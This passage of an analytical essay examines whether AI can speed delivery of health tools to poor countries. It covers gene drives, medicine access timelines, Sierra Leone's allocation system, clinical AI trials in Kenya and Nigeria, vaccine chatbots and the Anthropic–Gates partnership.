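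The leading idea for malaria is a gene drive, a piece of engineered DNA that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary genes. A parent normally passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random, so an engineered gene found in 1% of mosquitoes would stay rare. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

The drive can spread quickly. If the copying never fails, mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does not harm its carriers, then a mosquito lacks the drive only if both its parents did. The share without it is therefore squared in each generation. If 1% of mosquitoes carry the drive at first, the share without it falls from 99% to 98%, then 96%, then 92%, and drops below 1% after nine generations, which takes mosquitoes less than a year. Drives that reduce fertility would spread more slowly, and mosquitoes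 could become resistant to them. Still, in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive that makes females infertile had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

Nobody has released a gene drive in the wild. Works in Progress' *The ultra selfish gene* blames this delay for the deaths of millions of children, a claim that assumes a drive would work as well outdoors as it does in a cage. Center for Health Security (2022) warns that a drive could have unintended genetic effects, spread to closely related species or fail. Regalado, in *The Extinction Invention*, reported that the Gates Foundation expected gene drives to be ready years before an effective malaria vaccine, but two vaccines are now in use and the drives are still in laboratories.

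### Who has to agree

People who distrust a change to the local mosquitoes can't opt out of it, as they could with a vaccine. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* suggests that the African public, and not only scientists, may make the final decision.

Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use gene drives, had worked in Burkina Faso for more than a decade. On 11 August 2025 it released genetically modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. These mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive, and the national biosafety agency had approved the release. Eleven days later, after a campaign by opponents who distrusted the technology and its foreign funders, the military government suspended all of the project's work in the country and ordered its remaining samples destroyed.

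The suspension shows that the consent of regulators and villagers is not enough if national leaders object. It does not prove that most people in Burkina Faso opposed the project, since a military government made the decision. A gene drive does not need a campaign in every district, which makes it easy to deliver but also easy to block. A government can end a mosquito project with a single order, whereas a vaccination campaign that meets resistance in one district can carry on in the next. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so neighbouring countries could reasonably demand a say.

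Amodei observes that individuals tend to adopt useful health products, while the technologies that society holds back usually depend on collective political decisions. A gene drive makes malaria control depend on a collective political decision rather than on individuals adopting a product.

### How long new medicines take to reach the poor

Most new tools will be drugs and vaccines, and Amodei claims that these have a strong record of deployment once developed. The record is good over a long enough period. The table shows roughly how long four products took to reach half of the people worldwide who were meant to get them.

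| Product | First in use | Reached half | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1981 | mid-2000s | about 24 |
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | 2016 | 20 |
| Pneumococcal conjugate vaccine | 2000 | 2021 | 21 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 2020 | 2021 | 1 |

Even from first use, the three older products took at least twice as long as the five to ten years in Amodei's 50% forecast for the poorest countries. The figures for those products are also worldwide, so they include rich countries.

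Price explains much of the delay. Few poor countries used the hepatitis B vaccine before Gavi began paying for it in the early 2000s. The first pneumococcal conjugate vaccine, which protects against a major cause of pneumonia, took nine years to reach a low-income country's routine programme. HIV drugs began reaching millions of people in poorer countries only in 2004, after generic manufacturers cut prices and donors set up large funds, as Kraus and Andre describe. AIDS deaths peaked that year at 2.1 million and have since fallen by 73%. The drugs had existed for eight years by then, and improving them would not have saved people who could not afford treatment.

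COVID-19 vaccines moved much faster, but mostly in richer places. Berkley tells Glennerster that a country supported by Gavi gave its first dose 39 days after the United Kingdom did, the shortest such gap ever. That date matches the start of vaccination in India, which makes its own vaccines. The first shipment from COVAX, the scheme that bought doses for poorer countries, reached Ghana more than five weeks later. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Berkley blames a lack of early funding. COVAX eventually raised $12.5 billion but had only $400 million in cash at the end of 2020. Glennerster cites research attributing 60% to 75% of the delay to poorer countries ordering later.

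The record also makes medicine look better than it is, because it covers only products that somebody chose to develop. Works in Progress argues that a malaria vaccine took so long partly because the parasite is complicated and partly because companies saw little profit in a disease of the poor. AI could ease this problem by making such research cheaper, even if it did nothing for distribution.

Lenacapavir is the most encouraging recent case. It reached sub-Saharan Africa about five months after regulators first approved it for preventing HIV, and The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first new HIV prevention tool to arrive in rich and poorer countries in the same year. The Global Fund attributes the speed to work on prices, financing and supply chains, so the drug's twice-yearly dosing does not fully explain it. The first generic version arrived in Zambia in November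 2026. Generic doses should cost $40 per person a year in eligible countries from 2027, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), compared with a US list price of about $28,000.

Lenacapavir arrived quickly, but it has reached far fewer people than it needs to. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received the injection, while South Africa alone would need to treat at least a million people a year to halve its new infections. At the generic price, the drug for a million people would cost $40 million a year, not including the cost of testing patients and giving the injections. International aid for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, the year lenacapavir arrived.

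## Second reply: AI could improve the institutions that deliver

Amodei rejects the last premise of the delivery objection, that AI cannot remove the obstacles between a medical tool and the people who need it. He argues that eradicating a disease, or making a poor country rich, depends on many decisions, and that more intelligence would improve them even if human constraints remain. AI could improve the planning and logistics of health campaigns and help donors choose what to fund. Amodei was an early donor to GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and learned from it that some health charities achieve far more than others. He imagines an AI that helps people obtain every public service they are legally entitled to, though he is much less confident about this idea. Faster economic growth would also give poor countries more money for health.

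Amodei's doubts about corruption and distrust of treatment still apply, and he adds that any plan would have to account for weak institutions. How much AI can help therefore depends on whether the obstacle is poor planning, a shortage of skilled staff, distrust, or a lack of money and political will.

### Planning and logistics

Some of the best field evidence for Amodei's view comes from Sierra Leone, which has promised free care and medicine to pregnant women and young children since 2010. Clinics receive these medicines once a quarter. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled, partly because other clinics had more medicine than they could use before it expired.

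In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built with the government to match supply to need. It forecasts demand for each product at each clinic with a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. When the system was first used, no clinic had more than 37 months of records for a product, and many records had gaps. The system therefore pools data across clinics and relies more on local population estimates where records are poor. It then calculates the allocation that would leave the least demand unmet. Officials could override the result but mostly followed it.

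In 2023 the government tried the system in five randomly chosen districts of the country's 16. The researchers compared 312 clinics and hospitals there with 746 elsewhere, giving more weight to those with similar earlier trends. Patients in the five districts received an estimated 19% more of the medicines than they otherwise would have. The government then adopted the system nationwide, paying $30 a month in server fees.

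The 19% figure measures medicines dispensed, not illnesses or deaths prevented. Five districts is also a small number, so chance differences between them could have affected the result. The system had no clear effect on how often clinics ran out of stock, though its designers had not aimed to reduce this. Larger facilities gained 36%, while the gain at smaller ones was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers visited one small health post, it was closed for two days in a row.

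If the share of requests filled rose in proportion to the medicines dispensed, it would have gone from 58% to about 69%, leaving nearly a third of requests unfilled. Filling many of those may require more medicine, and Sierra Leone depends largely on international donors for its supply.

This is good evidence that software can remove part of a delivery obstacle, but weaker evidence about powerful AI. Random forests are more than 20 years old, and the system spread quickly because it used records that the health ministry already collected. An American-funded project had been trying since 2018 to digitise more of the country's supply data, but by 2023 it had reached only about 8% of facilities. A better forecasting model would still have to use the same patchy records, so further gains may be small. Amodei himself lists lack of data as one of the limits on what intelligence can achieve.

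There is less evidence about AI in disease modelling. Anthropic is working with the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling to improve the forecasts that guide where malaria and tuberculosis treatments go. So far, the company describes the benefits of related work as faster reports and better information. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the WHO's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. Knowing about this gap is useful, but closing it may take more midwives or better transport.

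### Clinics without enough doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. Bad care also kills many people who do reach a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that in poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already entered the health system. Good advice from AI could therefore save lives even if access to care stayed the same.

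Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested this idea with OpenAI. Its AI Consult tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Reviewers identified these errors from written records, so the study did not establish whether patients recovered better.

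Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 52 clinical officers, who have three years of training rather than a medical degree, to use it and 51 to work without it. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes, and reviewers more often judged their treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians worked without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

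The trial makes a large benefit in these clinics unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Penda already monitors the quality of its care closely, so the tool might help more in a worse clinic. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases. Cost was not an obstacle, since the AI cost four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

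*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that better notes may not mean better care. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from an AI model. A doctor separately examined and treated each patient. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans.

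The AI also had mixed effects on laboratory testing. It led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected. They followed about a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that matched the doctor's decisions.

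Both studies took place in 2025, and Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o. Newer models are far better and would presumably give better advice. But when Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. They also cite an earlier randomised trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved patients' health, a result that text advice has not yet matched.

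Companies are expanding medical AI anyway. International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Taking Medical AI Global With a New Partnership* (2026) reports on a plan to bring it to about 100 countries, including Sudan, Uganda and Haiti.

### Persuading people to accept vaccines

Amodei suggests that AI could help people understand the science behind treatments they distrust. Several research teams have tested chatbots for this, but some measured only what people intended to do. Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* describes a scripted Facebook chatbot that made unvaccinated people in Kenya and Nigeria more willing to get a COVID vaccine, especially those who had been most hesitant. The researchers did not check how many later got vaccinated.

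Intentions to vaccinate can fade quickly. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as they knew, had not been vaccinated against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Talking to GPT-4o for at least three minutes made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate, but the effect had disappeared after 45 days. Government leaflets worked at least as well at first, and some of their effect lasted. Neither the chatbot nor the leaflets increased the number of vaccinations parents reported.

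Three other trials counted vaccinations and found increases. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) tested a WhatsApp chatbot about COVID vaccines among adults in a poor province. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied parents of schoolgirls in China. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people aged 65 and over in Hong Kong.

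| Trial | People | Vaccinated, comparison group | Vaccinated, chatbot group | Evidence of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 249,705 | 0.7% | 2.3% | Health ministry records |
| China | 2,671 | 0.1% | 1.3% | Parents' reports |
| Hong Kong | 374 | 18.7% | 29.4% | Receipts |

Hou and colleagues' main result, 7.1% against 1.8%, looks larger because it includes parents who had only booked an appointment. Some of those bookings may have led to vaccinations after the two-week trial ended.

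These chatbots seem to have worked more by helping willing people act than by persuading unwilling ones. Before the trial, more than 70% of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, and the chatbot did not significantly raise that share. The Argentine chatbot told people whether they were due for a dose, helped them find a vaccination site and sent a reminder. Brown and colleagues left out anyone who had never had a COVID vaccine, because they thought such people would probably refuse.

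The chatbots in Argentina and Hong Kong were also simple. One used fixed menus, and the other matched keywords to prepared answers. Their success suggests that convenience and reminders matter, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent AI would persuade people who object to vaccines. The Center for Global Development article argues that AI will not restore lost trust, and that careless use of chatbots could spread misinformation.

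Messages that are cheap to send can still cost a lot per additional vaccination. Brown and colleagues put that cost at $46, more than the estimated $26.60 it takes to fully vaccinate a Nigerian child against malaria with R21. They ran the trial when few people wanted another COVID vaccine, so the cost might be lower for a vaccine in greater demand.

### What the Gates partnership could pay for

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a partnership worth $200 million over four years, in grants, credits for using Claude and technical support. The largest part is for health in poorer countries, and the rest is for education and economic mobility. Besides disease forecasting, the partners plan to help health ministries use data to assign staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. They will also use Claude to look for possible vaccines and drugs, starting with polio, HPV and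 preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy.

This comes to $50 million a year across all these fields, and some of it is credits and staff time, which cannot buy vaccines. For comparison, Nigeria has about 7.7 million births a year. Giving R21 to every child born there in one year would cost about $120 million for the doses alone. If rollout cost as much as in the pilots of the older malaria vaccine, the total would be about $200 million, as much as the whole partnership.

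But the partnership's purpose is to make other spending work better. If better planning made the world's $3.9 billion of annual malaria spending 1.3% more effective, the gain would be worth about $50 million a year, enough to match the partnership's annual budget. Sierra Leone's results make such a gain plausible, although a country that already plans well would benefit less.

The Gates Foundation is also spending more on AI. It will put at least $1 billion over two years into AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to Bishop (2026), *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*. But the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, says efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

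### Could growth pay for delivery?

Amodei's most ambitious answer to the shortage of money is that AI could make poor countries much richer. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, with half the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technologies. That would be about twice the 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century, which was some of the fastest growth on record.

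The table starts from Amodei's figure for sub-Saharan Africa's GDP, $2,000 per person, and public health spending of $10 per person, as in Nigeria. It assumes public health spending stays the same share of the economy.

| Scenario | Income after 5 years | Income after 10 years | Health budget after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person grows 20% a year | $5,000 | $12,400 | $62 |
| Economy grows 20%, population 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 | $48 |
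| Income per person grows 10% a year | $3,200 | $5,200 | $26 |

The middle row matters because Amodei's 20% is growth in the whole economy, and sub-Saharan Africa's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, so income per person would grow more slowly. He says that 20% growth would bring the region to China's present income per person in five to ten years. That income is about $13,000, and even in the most favourable row the region takes slightly more than ten years to reach it.

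A health budget of $62 would still greatly increase what a government could afford. Vaccinating every Nigerian newborn with R21 would take about 1.5% of it at today's prices, rather than 9%. But the budget would not buy six times as much of everything, because nurses' wages tend to rise with national income.

Countries could also lose outside help as they grow. A country with an income of $1,500 per person, growing 20% a year, would pass Gavi's $1,810 eligibility threshold in just over a year, long before its own budget had grown much.

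Amodei calls the 20% a goal and says it is "not what happens by default". Governments would have to choose to follow AI's economic advice, and he expects some to be sceptical. He doubts that AI could plan a whole economy, and thinks governments should not hand over economic policy even if it could. He also worries that automation will make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to develop. If governments ignored the advice and only the technologies spread, his split of the 20% implies growth of 10% before allowing for population growth, as in the table's last row.

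The argument is also partly circular. Amodei expects some of the growth to come from eradicating malaria, AIDS and parasitic worms, but here he relies on growth to help pay for defeating them. Better health and higher incomes could reinforce each other, but somebody would have to pay for the early rounds of treatment before the growth arrived.

### Budgets, wars and consent

Critics can accept all the field evidence and reply that advice does not produce funding, peace or consent. Donor governments cut health aid in 2025 even though they already had good evidence that vaccines and bed nets save lives. Militants attack polio vaccinators in Pakistan, and Burkina Faso's government stopped a mosquito project that its own regulators had approved. A better forecast would not have settled any of these conflicts. Helping people claim their entitlements would not be enough either, since mothers in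 Sierra Leone were already entitled to free medicines that their clinics often did not have.

Amodei's defenders can answer that technology and growth reduce how much political support health programmes need. Sierra Leone's allocation system needed officials' cooperation but almost no money, so nobody had to persuade a donor to fund a new supply chain. A finance minister who refuses to spend 9% of the health budget on one vaccine might agree to 1.5%. Cheaper tools would also let a country continue a programme after a donor leaves, as many tuberculosis programmes did in 2025.

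This reply is strongest where a government wants to protect its people but cannot afford to. It is much weaker where a government neglects a minority, fighting keeps health workers out, or parents refuse a free vaccine. Malaria deaths could fall a long way even if those problems remain, because many countries with high malaria rates already want more nets, drugs and vaccines than they can buy. Eradicating polio or measles is harder, since the virus can survive in the few places where lower costs make little difference.
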